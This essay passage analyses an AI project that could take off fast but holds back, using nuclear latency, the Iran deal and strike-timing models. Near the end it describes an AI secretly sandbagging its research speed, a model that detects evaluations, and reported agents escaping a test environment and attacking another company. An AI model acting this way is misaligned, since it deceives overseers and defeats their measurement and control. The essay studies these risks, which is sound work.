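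In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States also offered to give up its weapons once an international body controlled all atomic work. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their weapons first. Neither side would make itself vulnerable by relying on the other's promise, which is the commitment problem again.

The United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, so Stalin had seen that it was willing to use them as well as able to. The Soviet Union may therefore have been reacting to more than American ability. An AI project that has never taken off fast gives its rivals no such demonstration. Western European governments faced the same American monopoly and had the same evidence about what the bombs could do, but they expected the Americans to use them differently and sought an alliance, which they got in 1949.

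The United States may later have had another chance to destroy the Soviet nuclear arsenal in a first strike. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes how the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean. But a successful first strike would have required finding every submarine, mobile launcher and land-based missile at once, since the missiles on a single surviving submarine could devastate the attacker. American leaders may have held back because they could not be sure of finding them all, and an outsider who saw only their restraint could not tell whether it came from this doubt or from good intentions.

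### Countries that stopped short of the bomb

A larger group of cases comes from countries that could build nuclear weapons but have not. Political scientists call this ability nuclear latency. The hardest part of making a bomb is getting fissile material, so researchers usually look for plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) reports that 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, and only 10 of them went on to acquire weapons.

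Countries can benefit from being able to build nuclear weapons without building them. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann describes three ways. A country can threaten to build a bomb if others provoke it, threaten to build one and then use it, or leave others unsure whether it already has one. In 1961, for example, President Nasser of Egypt said that his country would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel did. According to a 1999 American intelligence estimate, Japan's nuclear industry could have produced a crude bomb within a year. Fuhrmann (2025) writes in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* that Joe Biden, as vice president, told Xi Jinping that Japan could do so "virtually overnight" if China did not help to restrain North Korea.

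Researchers disagree about whether nuclear latency deters other states. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that other states were less likely to start military disputes with latent countries. But Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that it "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They also predicted that latency would probably do more harm than good to Iran's economy and military security.

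Fuhrmann's later book tries to explain when each result holds. He and his colleagues identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. He also classified each country's programme as restrained or unrestrained. A programme is unrestrained if the country's leaders have decided to build a bomb, have made it a national priority with broad domestic support, and do not intend to reverse course. In a restrained programme, leaders may have considered building one but have not decided to do so.

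In one test from *Influence Without Arms* (2024), which he presented in a talk, Fuhrmann measured how similarly pairs of rival countries voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010. He compared how this changed after one country in a pair gained the technology to make nuclear weapons material with how it changed in comparable pairs. The book's statistical chapter, "Reaping Rewards", applies the same general approach to fatal military disputes, crises and American troop deployments.

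| After a country gains the technology | Restrained programme | Unrestrained programme |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of foreign policy preferences with a rival | Rises by 8–12%, for at least six years | Falls by 10–32% |
| International crises | Fewer | Less reliably deterred |
| Rivals' own weapons programmes | Less likely to produce a bomb | Arms races |
| Preventive attack | Weaker reasons for one | Significant risk |

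These results may help explain why the earlier studies disagree. If we take the middle of each range, two restrained programmes for every unrestrained one would give an average change close to zero. A study that looked only at ability could therefore find a benefit, a harm or no effect, depending on which countries it included. This is only a possible explanation, since the studies measured different outcomes.

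If Fuhrmann is right, the same ability can improve relations with a rival or damage them, depending on what its owner intends to do with it. But a researcher can classify a programme with hindsight, whereas rivals had to guess its purpose at the time. Comparing changes over time also cannot rule out that a thaw between two countries both discouraged one of them from building a bomb and brought their votes closer together. And agreement at the United Nations is a low-stakes outcome, so it is weak evidence of how a government would behave if it thought its survival was at stake.

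Rivals may also doubt someone's restraint more as that party's ability grows. Volpe (2017) argues in *Atomic Leverage* that countries seeking concessions from Washington have a "sweet spot", because a country too far from a bomb can't credibly threaten to build one and a country too close can't credibly promise not to. Fuhrmann thinks that being closer is better for deterrence, provided that the country can still reassure others. Project A, three months from overwhelming superiority, would probably be well past Volpe's sweet spot.

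A database by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps lists 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a state seriously considered a preventive attack on another's nuclear plants. Attacks tend to come before the plants start operating, because bombing an active site could spread radioactive material. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin defended the raid by saying that the alternative was to sit by while Saddam Hussein made atomic bombs. Begin was reacting to an ability that Iraq did not yet have, though his opinion of Saddam clearly mattered too.

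Nobody has tested what happens if every major rival holds back. In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell proposed that nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the means to rebuild them, so that the prospect of rearmament would deter war. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought this would make each state hurry to rearm in case another did so first. Waltz's argument applies quite directly to two AI projects that both hold back. The record of countries that could build nuclear weapons but haven't does not settle whether he was right, because they all held back while other countries already had the bomb.

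The stakes also differ, because a country that quickly builds a bomb gains a way to deter attack but doesn't gain control over the United States or Russia. A rival that thought A's takeoff would be decisive would have much more to lose than anyone would from a Japanese bomb. The mild reactions to most latent countries are therefore weak evidence that rivals would leave A alone.

### Iran

The clearest example of governments bargaining over an unused ability is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which has long denied wanting a bomb. Before the deal, Iran's breakout time, meaning the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, was an estimated two to three months. In the White House's *Background Conference Call on Iran* (2015), an official says President Obama required a breakout time of at least one year, lasting for ten years. Building a working weapon would take longer.

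The deal limited Iran to about 5,000 basic centrifuges at its Natanz plant and ended enrichment at Fordow, a site inside a mountain. For 15 years, Iran could keep only 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, down from roughly 10,000, and could not enrich it beyond 3.67%, while a bomb needs about 90%. Inspectors would follow the supply chain from uranium ore to centrifuge factories to make a second programme harder to hide.

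Negotiators chose the one-year figure based on how long a response would take. Obama said in an interview reported by KCUR (2015), a public radio station in Kansas City, that if Iran threw out the inspectors and tried to build a bomb, "we'd have over a year to respond". This is essentially the ability test, since Iran could keep enriching uranium as long as its fastest route to a bomb was slower than everyone else's reaction. Like Gan's pause, the deal had a time limit, and Obama admitted that the more relevant fear was about years 13 to 15, when Iran would have better centrifuges.

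The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked for a while. Obama reported a year later that Iran had shipped out 98% of its enriched uranium and dismantled two thirds of its centrifuges, and that its breakout time was now about a year. Other governments lifted nuclear sanctions in return. Iran's stated intentions changed those governments' behaviour only after inspectors had confirmed that it had given up part of its ability.

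The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then moved steadily closer to a bomb. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. On 12 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the Embassy of Israel cites the finding as part of its justification. The United States joined the campaign, which lasted 12 days.

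Since Iran had not built a weapon, others were reacting to what it could do and to what they thought it would do. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu cited both, saying that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and had taken unprecedented steps in recent months to turn the uranium into weapons, according to the Israeli news agency TPS (2025). American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb. The United States attacked anyway, which suggests that Iran's ability weighed heavily in the decision.

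Ability alone does not explain the timing, though. Before 2015, Iran was only two or three months from having enough material for a bomb, yet nobody bombed its enrichment plants. By 2025 its stockpile was far more dangerous, but Israeli attacks had also weakened its air defences and its ally Hezbollah, so striking Iran had become less risky. In the bargaining model from earlier, the follower expected to lose less by attacking and had also grown more afraid.

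Two months before the strikes, Fuhrmann had warned that Iran's position was weak because some American and Israeli officials thought it was determined to build a bomb. A threat to build one if attacked loses its force when the other side expects the bomb regardless. He also thought Iran might still deter an attack by convincing others that its programme would survive. Iran's former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani had been more confident in 2005, saying that mastering the fuel cycle would make an attack "foolhardy". Mastering it did not deter Israel or the United States. After a second war had begun, Fuhrmann's *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026) still listed reassurance as a condition for success, along with high stakes and the means to make fissile material.

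The bombing seems to have delayed Iran's nuclear program less than the deal did. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. But American agencies estimated that the strikes had set Iran back by anywhere from a few months to two years, DW reported. The IAEA inspected almost daily before June 2025, but it has not returned to the bombed sites since and does not know where the highly enriched uranium is. It had planned to inspect a newly declared plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started, and 17 months later it still did not know exactly where the plant was.

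The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in late February 2026. President Trump has long insisted that the attack was meant to prevent an Iranian bomb (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, 2026). By November Iran was raising the prospect of enriching uranium to 90% (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, 2026).

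An attack on a project like A might have similar side effects, and copies of a model are much easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium. Destroying some of A's data centres would delay it, but would also give it a reason to shut out any inspectors it had admitted and finish the leap as soon as it could.

### Narrow AI abilities in 2026

AI companies have also begun to hold back particular abilities. None of the three cases from 2026 involves a latent ability to take off fast. An AI that finds software flaws or breaks codes may be dangerous, but neither skill by itself produces better AI or gives its owner overwhelming superiority.

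In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. These organisations were preparing for the misuse of such a model before attackers had one. An outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic held back this class of model only until June, when it announced Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

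Anthropic published the attack it found on HAWK, so this case involved no restraint. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* on 28 July that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the scheme's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the report.

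Nobody had deployed HAWK, so an attacker had nothing to break into. Its designers withdrew it solely because an attack was possible. Anthropic's intentions were irrelevant, since anyone who read the result could have used it. The designers could act within a day because withdrawing an unused standard is easy. Replacing a cipher that banks and governments already rely on would take years, and a rival that wanted to stop A would have to do something much harder than withdraw a proposal.

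The last case is still unfolding. In early December The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause.

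As far as anyone has reported, the NSA was responding to an ability the companies had disclosed voluntarily, not to an attack. That openness may be why the agency made a request rather than doing anything harsher, although American companies would probably have received a request in any case. The NSA's motives are mixed, because its job includes breaking foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

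In all three cases, the people responding had no reason to fear that Anthropic or OpenAI would use these abilities to dominate them. They worried mostly about third parties. B's government would worry about third parties and also about A itself, so these cases probably understate how strongly a foreign rival would react.

### Abilities that nobody noticed

All of these examples are well known because somebody reacted to them. An ability that alarmed no one gives historians little to write about, so famous cases will make unused power look more provocative than it usually is.

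Fuhrmann argues that in the early 1980s Belgium could plausibly have built a bomb before Argentina. Argentina was working on fissile material and worried other governments. Belgium had stopped such work, and there is no sign that anybody gave much thought to a Belgian bomb. Yet in 1958, when Belgium was planning a pilot plant to separate plutonium, the CIA had predicted "strong pressures" to build weapons there if France and West Germany did. Belgium still had the knowledge in the 1980s, but it was no longer doing anything that drew attention to it.

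Fuhrmann's list of countries with nuclear latency leaves out some that might be able to build a bomb, because it covers only those that have worked on enrichment or reprocessing. He thinks a highly industrialised country with no such programme might be able to build one in less than a year if it made this its top priority. Nobody has counted how many countries this is true of, or measured how rarely their neighbours worry about it.

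The list is still a better guide than a collection of crises because it selects countries by their ability, whether or not other countries reacted. Foreign governments have bombed the nuclear sites of only a few countries on it, which suggests that attacks are uncommon. Dividing the 18 cases in which governments seriously considered an attack by 31 or 33 would not give a valid rate, because one country can appear in several cases and some of the targets had no working plants.

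A lack of reaction from rivals is also hard to interpret. Belgium's neighbours may have known what it could do and trusted it, or they may not have thought about it. A rival that trusts A will probably stay calm when it learns more about how fast A could go, but a rival that has overlooked the possibility might not. A's ability would lie in data centres that serve ordinary customers, much as Belgium's lay in ordinary industry. B could therefore overlook it, so several years without a reaction would be poor evidence that B trusted A.

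## Why would a project hold back, and who else could take the step?

A's rivals would like to know how long it will hold back, which depends partly on why it is doing so. The most obvious reason is that A may be unable to control what it would build at full speed. In that case, it should wait until the danger has fallen far enough, and people disagree about how long that would take.

### How long a careful project would wait

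Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, new medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching now is better than never launching unless the launch has more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

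Waiting a while may be better still, because researchers can use the time to make the system safer. Bostrom expects this work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, safety work reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

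| Risk of catastrophe if launched at once | Best pause | Risk left after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |

A simple rule reproduces these pauses. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each extra year raises the chance of a good outcome by a larger proportion than the share of people who die that year, which is 2.5% in Bostrom's model. With a starting risk of 50%, the chance of a good outcome is 74% after 1.3 years. Another year of slow safety work would raise it to only about 75%. That is a proportional gain of 1.8%, less than the 2.5% who would die, so launching is better than waiting.

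Before the capability exists, Bostrom would often favor getting there faster. Suppose it is ten years away, the risk today is 50%, and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. If people could choose freely, the best plan would be to get the capability immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 8.7 years before the system would otherwise exist. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Anyone who followed this advice would deliberately create a project like A, which has the ability and has not yet used it.

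Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argued for more restraint in a 2026 essay. He thinks leaving out future generations is a glaring moral omission, and that a wise civilisation would probably delay superintelligence by several years. If other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, he argues, a delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points a year. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that reduction for years, though maybe not for decades.

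Part of the disagreement comes from the death rate. About 0.75% of people die each year (60 million of 8 billion). Bostrom's 2.5% is the constant rate that gives people 40 more years on average. Real death rates start low and rise with age, so his figure overstates how many people would die during a short pause. Using 0.75% in the rule above lengthens the best pause at a starting risk of 50% from 1.3 years to 6.3, even if future generations count for nothing. A's three years of slow work would be too long on Bostrom's figure and too short on Carlsmith's.

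But Carlsmith doesn't think that every risk, however small, justifies a delay. Some people who want a pause would end it only after a formal proof of safety or a near-universal consensus. He objects that other dangers continue in the meantime, so people should weigh the benefits of each further year of delay against its drawbacks. Those dangers could also grow. In Bostrom's scenario, if the death rate doubled once the capability existed, for example because weaker AI had spread new weapons, the best pause at a starting risk of 20% would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

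The simplest pause is one that a leading project takes on its own, which both writers call burning a lead. It needs no treaty or regulator. Bostrom also likes that it ends automatically when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become a permanent ban. But the pause can last only as long as the project's lead, and Bostrom thinks that whoever is ahead today leads by a few months.

### Why people leave power unused

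Governments and companies rarely decide by calculating expected life-years. In 2014, Bostrom listed other reasons why a group with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it, using the American nuclear monopoly as his example.

A project might hold back because its leaders dislike large gambles, since people value each further gain less than the last. A state, for example, will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. Many people also follow rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefit, or settle for an outcome that is good enough. Leaders may be unsure what would happen after they took power, since revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised. They may also want to avoid the harm involved, which would have been almost unthinkable in a nuclear war for world conquest.

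Conspirators also have to worry about each other. If 60 people in a group of 100 seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 could turn on the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 could then turn on the other 15. Everyone in the original group therefore has some reason to uphold the rules that prevent the first seizure.

Most of these reasons also apply to A's earlier decision about whether to sprint, because a sprint is irreversible, has no precedent and could leave a few people in charge of everyone else. The reason that weakens fastest is the prospect of heavy losses. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, with nobody hurt, and thinks that country would find this much more tempting than a nuclear first strike. A government that holds back because conquest would bring heavy losses might stop holding back once it could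 avoid them.

Bostrom thought an AI might not share any of these inhibitions. It might always find more resources useful. It might see the consequences more clearly than people do, and if it were a single agent, it would have no fellow conspirators to fear. He was writing before today's language models, which learn from human writing and might pick up some human scruples from it. It is also unclear whether a million copies of one model would act as a single agent.

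### Can a leader afford to keep its discoveries?

Holding back is easier for a project that can stay ahead while it waits. In the comments on his 2019 post about soft takeoff, Kokotajlo debated with Christiano whether a leader could do this by keeping its discoveries to itself. Kokotajlo thought it could, because the leader could still use whatever others published or sold, while they could not use what it kept. He argued that rivals could cut it off only with something like a worldwide embargo, and that a coalition with that much power might as well annex the leader or shut it down. He also thought the leader would not need income straight away, noting that DeepMind was then losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year.

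Christiano replied that companies let others use their technology because they get paid for it, and they spend the money developing more. A project that sells nothing has less to spend on computing power, so it keeps falling further behind those that sell. If its technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could dominate the world economy just by selling products. But he accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

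He had made a related argument in a 2014 guest contribution to Grace's reading group, that a small team with better technology will still usually do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

Kokotajlo came to partly accept the point about money. If AI makes the economy grow extremely fast, investors who can afford a secretive project one year may be much poorer three years later than those who backed projects that sold their products. But he thought a government could avoid this by taxing the whole booming economy and using the money to fund a project that shares nothing.

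He later found that his post had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake that matters more for a project that waits. In his review of the post, he wrote that if a leader produced only a small share of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

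A could sell access to its human-level AI but hold back from using it to develop a successor. This would answer Christiano's point, since the sales would give A money for chips. But B could buy access and use the AI to speed up its own research, so the more A sells, the sooner B may close the six-month gap.

### The suicide region

Even a project that can afford to wait may be afraid to. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist David Tan models two identical rivals who are each deciding whether to launch first. Launching costs I. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the rivals get a prize worth V, of which the follower receives a share S. If it is not, both suffer damage D, no matter who launched it. Their expected payoffs are

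Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each side wants to be first when the leader's payoff is larger than the follower's, which happens when V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π]. The damage D reduces both payoffs equally, so a worse catastrophe doesn't discourage rushing. It does make launching less worthwhile, because the leader gains on average only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where both sides rush even though each expects a net loss from launching.

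Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a side loses 1 by launching, and each side loses 100 in a catastrophe. Both sides rush whenever the prize exceeds 1.25, but without a rival, launching would be worthwhile only if the prize exceeded 26.25. With a prize of 20, a side loses 5 on average if it launches first and 20 if its rival does, so each would rather be the one to launch, even though both would lose nothing if neither launched.

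The cancellation depends on the assumption that somebody is about to launch anyway. Tan states this assumption, since he models a race that is already under way. Carlsmith drops it. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose you value a world order led by your country at 1, the one that would emerge if neither side rushed at 0.6, and extinction at 0. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5 on average and holding back together is worth 0.54, which makes this the same kind of trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. But a competitor that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever anyone else does.

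Disagreement about safety can make the race worse too. Suppose each side in Tan's example thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 60%. Letting the rival launch then carries an expected loss of 40. Launching first carries an expected loss of at most 21, even if the prize is worthless, so each side would rush. Both would believe they were doing it for everyone's safety, and the more they feared a catastrophe, the keener they would be to go first.

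Tan thinks that reliable monitoring would help for a while. If a leader can confirm that its rival won't be able to launch for a long time, it can go back to asking whether launching is worthwhile at all. A is in roughly this position until B reaches human-level AI. The danger returns towards the end, when a follower that sees the leader about to launch may rush out an unsafe system of its own. One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize, but in the example the loser would have to receive about 49% of it to stop the two sides launching before it was in their joint interest.

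### When A's ability stops being decisive

A's window depends on what B does. If B goes at full speed as soon as it reaches human-level AI, it finishes in month 9, as before. If A waits t months and then goes at full speed, it finishes in month 3 + 11t/12.

Finishing a day before B probably wouldn't be decisive, because A would need time to turn a superintelligence into control over its rivals. Nobody knows how long that would take. The table shows how long A can wait under different assumptions about this delay. It also covers the case where B starts only three months behind.

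| How far ahead of B A has to finish | Latest start if B is 6 months behind | Latest start if B is 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Any lead at all | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 1 month | 5.5 months | 2.2 months |
| 2 months | 4.4 months | 1.1 months |
| 3 months | 3.3 months | At once |

A can still take off fast after these dates. It could finish within three months, and governments with no AI project of their own would still need five months to respond. But A loses the ability to dominate B. Its takeoff could therefore be latently fast for all 36 months yet stop offering a decisive strategic advantage within the first seven.

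The window closes only if B sprints. If B reaches human-level AI and also holds back, A could break away at any time, and its lead at the finish would depend mostly on how long B took to notice. A would finish about five months ahead of a rival that took five months to notice, but only six weeks ahead of one that took a month. If B could not sprint, A's ability would stay decisive.

A six-month gap between the leader and its nearest follower is plausible, judging by past races. In 2014, Bostrom compared when the superpowers achieved six important technologies, including atomic bombs, satellites and intercontinental missiles. The nearest follower was between one month and five years behind.

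In Bostrom's model, the optimal pause at a starting risk of 50% is 1.3 years, but A has time for less than half of that. If safety work went at his rates, a pause of six and a half months would reduce the risk to about 32%, compared with 26% for the full pause. A leader that uses its whole lead to pause would therefore get almost three quarters of the benefit, because the most productive months come first. But to finish just before B, A's managers would have to start the sprint on the last possible day and accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

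### Who else could start the sprint

So far A has been a single decision-maker, but a real project contains many people and answers to others. In 2014, Bostrom distinguished the group that builds a system from the group that controls it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, mostly construction workers and building operators. The military controlled the scientists, the government directed the military, and the government ultimately answered to American voters, who made up about a tenth of the world's adults.

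Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff. A's managers might sincerely promise to hold back and then lose control of the decision to a defence ministry. The ministry might be more cautious than the company, but a rival could not count on that. A foreign government might also take over the project or attack it.

Someone inside the project could also start the sprint. A junior engineer probably couldn't, because it would use a large share of A's chips for months and colleagues would notice. A chief executive could order it, perhaps without breaking any law. Kokotajlo worries more generally about small groups taking control of large ones. He imagines a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism strengthened by its technology, rather than by force.

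A thief could also take the step if it had enough chips. If B stole A's model today and could run it at scale, the six-month gap would vanish and B could finish in three months. It is unclear how quickly a thief could use a stolen model. Bostrom thought a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach, even if it could watch the leader closely. A reader in Grace's group asked why such a rival couldn't run the leader's code. Another replied years later that the code might suit only the leader's computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost.

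If several people can start a sprint, restraint lasts only as long as all of them hold back. Suppose five parties could each start one, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one does so within A's 36 months is then about 54%. In the bargaining model, a rival considering an attack would have to count all of them when estimating the chance that someone exploits A's strength.

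### Could the AI take the step itself?

If A's AI systems do most of its research, they might also speed up the work or hold it back without approval. A's managers would know only if they could tell what the systems were able to do.

In May, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, published an outside review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, the kind of work a sprint would depend on. METR updated its review in advance to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version of its report. Because the argument covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, a project like A would need a new review each time its AI improved.

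An AI that can't do most of the research can't carry out a sprint by itself, so its weakness protects its developer. A's systems could, so A would have to rely on its monitoring, its tests and how it trained them.

Tests may not show whether a system is ready to launch, though. In one version of Bostrom's timing model, developers test the system repeatedly, launch soon if the results are good and keep working if they are bad. But Transformer, a news site about AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra detects when it is being evaluated, which makes it hard to tell a safe model from one that behaves well because it detects a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its tests much less informative. Developers also have less written reasoning to check, because Astra relies less than earlier models on reasoning in writing before it answers. Tomek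 Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this trend deeply worried him.

Mentions of being evaluated appeared much more often in Astra's written reasoning than in that of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer pointed out that the true rate may be higher, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning.

This is evidence that the model recognises tests, not that it deliberately does worse in them. But an AI that can recognise a test could in principle underperform on it, and A's estimate of its full speed depends on measuring how well its AI does research.

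If A's AI held back in this way, the estimate would be wrong. Suppose A's engineers measured how fast their AI researchers work and concluded that a sprint would take seven months. Since outsiders need five months to respond, A would count as latently slow. But if the AI had been working at only 60% of its full speed, the sprint would take just over four months, and the takeoff would be fast. A's managers might find out only when the AI stopped holding back.

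## Which strategic conclusions follow from ability, and which from actual pace?

Most advice about takeoff speed assumes that a project goes about as fast as it can. Project A could finish in 3 months but takes 36, so it is unclear whether advice for a fast or a slow takeoff applies to it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave three reasons to push for a slow takeoff: safety research would be better informed, concern about AI would spread through society, and there would probably be many competing projects. The first two benefits depend mainly on A's actual pace, but much of the third depends on its ability.

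### Time to learn

Safety researchers today must guess what form powerful AI will take, so some of their work may not help. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that researchers who could see the real systems might do work several times as valuable. A's slow passage gives researchers 36 months with such systems, whereas a sprint would give them 3. At the slower pace, each system would also be only a little stronger than the one before it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that the most workable ways of preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and help train stronger ones, an approach that works less well when abilities rise quickly.

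But waiting helps only if somebody uses the time for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its chips among customers, research into more capable AI, and safety research. With Gan's numbers, a one-year pause in which every chip serves customers would lower the monthly risk from any later system by about 40%, because he assumes that some safety research needs no chips. If the developer instead moved its capability research chips to safety research, the risk would fall by about 89%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

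Public concern also takes time to grow. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined that in a slow takeoff, support for safety work could match or exceed support for work on climate change, and people might do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* gives a reason to expect this. In a slow takeoff, many problems of controlling advanced AI will already have appeared in weaker systems, whereas in a fast one the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now.

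But outsiders can learn only from what they see. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff later gave details at a security conference. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) also mentions evidence that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. If A worked in secret for three years, its own staff would learn a great deal, but voters and legislators would learn very little.

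The 36 months are also not guaranteed. In the earlier example, each of five parties had a 5% chance of starting a sprint in any year. The chance that nobody starts one is 77% over the first year but only 46% over all three. So Cotton-Barratt and Ord's other advice, that safety researchers should prepare for a fast takeoff, still makes sense for A. Researchers could begin with the work that would matter most in a sprint and run longer projects alongside it.

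### Measuring takeoff by useful work

People care about clock time mostly because of what they can do with it, so *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful safety work people can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. If the first human-level AIs were simulated people who still cared about humanity, a takeoff of a few days might be fully under control, because they could do a great deal of work in that time. Tools that made every programmer 100 times as productive would have a similar effect. The post suggests rough measures, such as the number of AI safety papers published during that period, in the hope that someone will find a better one.

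Suppose A employs 1,000 safety researchers and their productivity stays the same.

| What A does | Length of the passage | Safety work done |
|---|---|---|
| Sprints | 3 months | 250 researcher-years |
| Holds back and keeps everyone on safety | 36 months | 3,000 researcher-years |
| Holds back but moves 900 of them to other work | 36 months | 300 researcher-years |
| Holds back for a year, then sprints | 14 months | About 1,170 researcher-years |

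By this measure, a takeoff with a well-used pause counts as slow, and one with a wasted pause counts as almost as fast as a sprint, whether or not A could have gone faster. If A holds back for a year and then sprints, the year of safety work keeps its value, even though outsiders get less warning of the sprint than they would have had at the start.

A commenter on the post objected that people can get far more done in a crisis than anyone expects, as factories did in the Second World War, so a forecast of how much work a takeoff will allow could be badly wrong. The commenter added that nobody knows how much work the problem needs, so even an accurate forecast wouldn't show whether people would do enough. The commenter concluded that people should want more clock time, and perhaps more "crisis time". The point about crisis time may count against A, since three calm years could produce less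 work per month than a shorter period in which everyone was alarmed.

Gan avoids part of the problem by measuring safety knowledge by how much it lowers risk. In his scenario, the most advanced system would carry 57 times the risk allowed by a limit of about 1% a month, so researchers have to halve the risk about 5.8 times. With every chip on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. A regulator who allows 30 months in total can keep risk within the limit only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. The commenter's second objection still applies here, because nobody knows how productive safety research would actually be.

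### Power, racing and single failures

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to produce many competing projects because developers would license their AI to others and rivals would have time to catch up. They weren't sure this would be good overall, but thought it would keep something closer to the existing balance of power in the short term and make the world less vulnerable to a failure in any one system.

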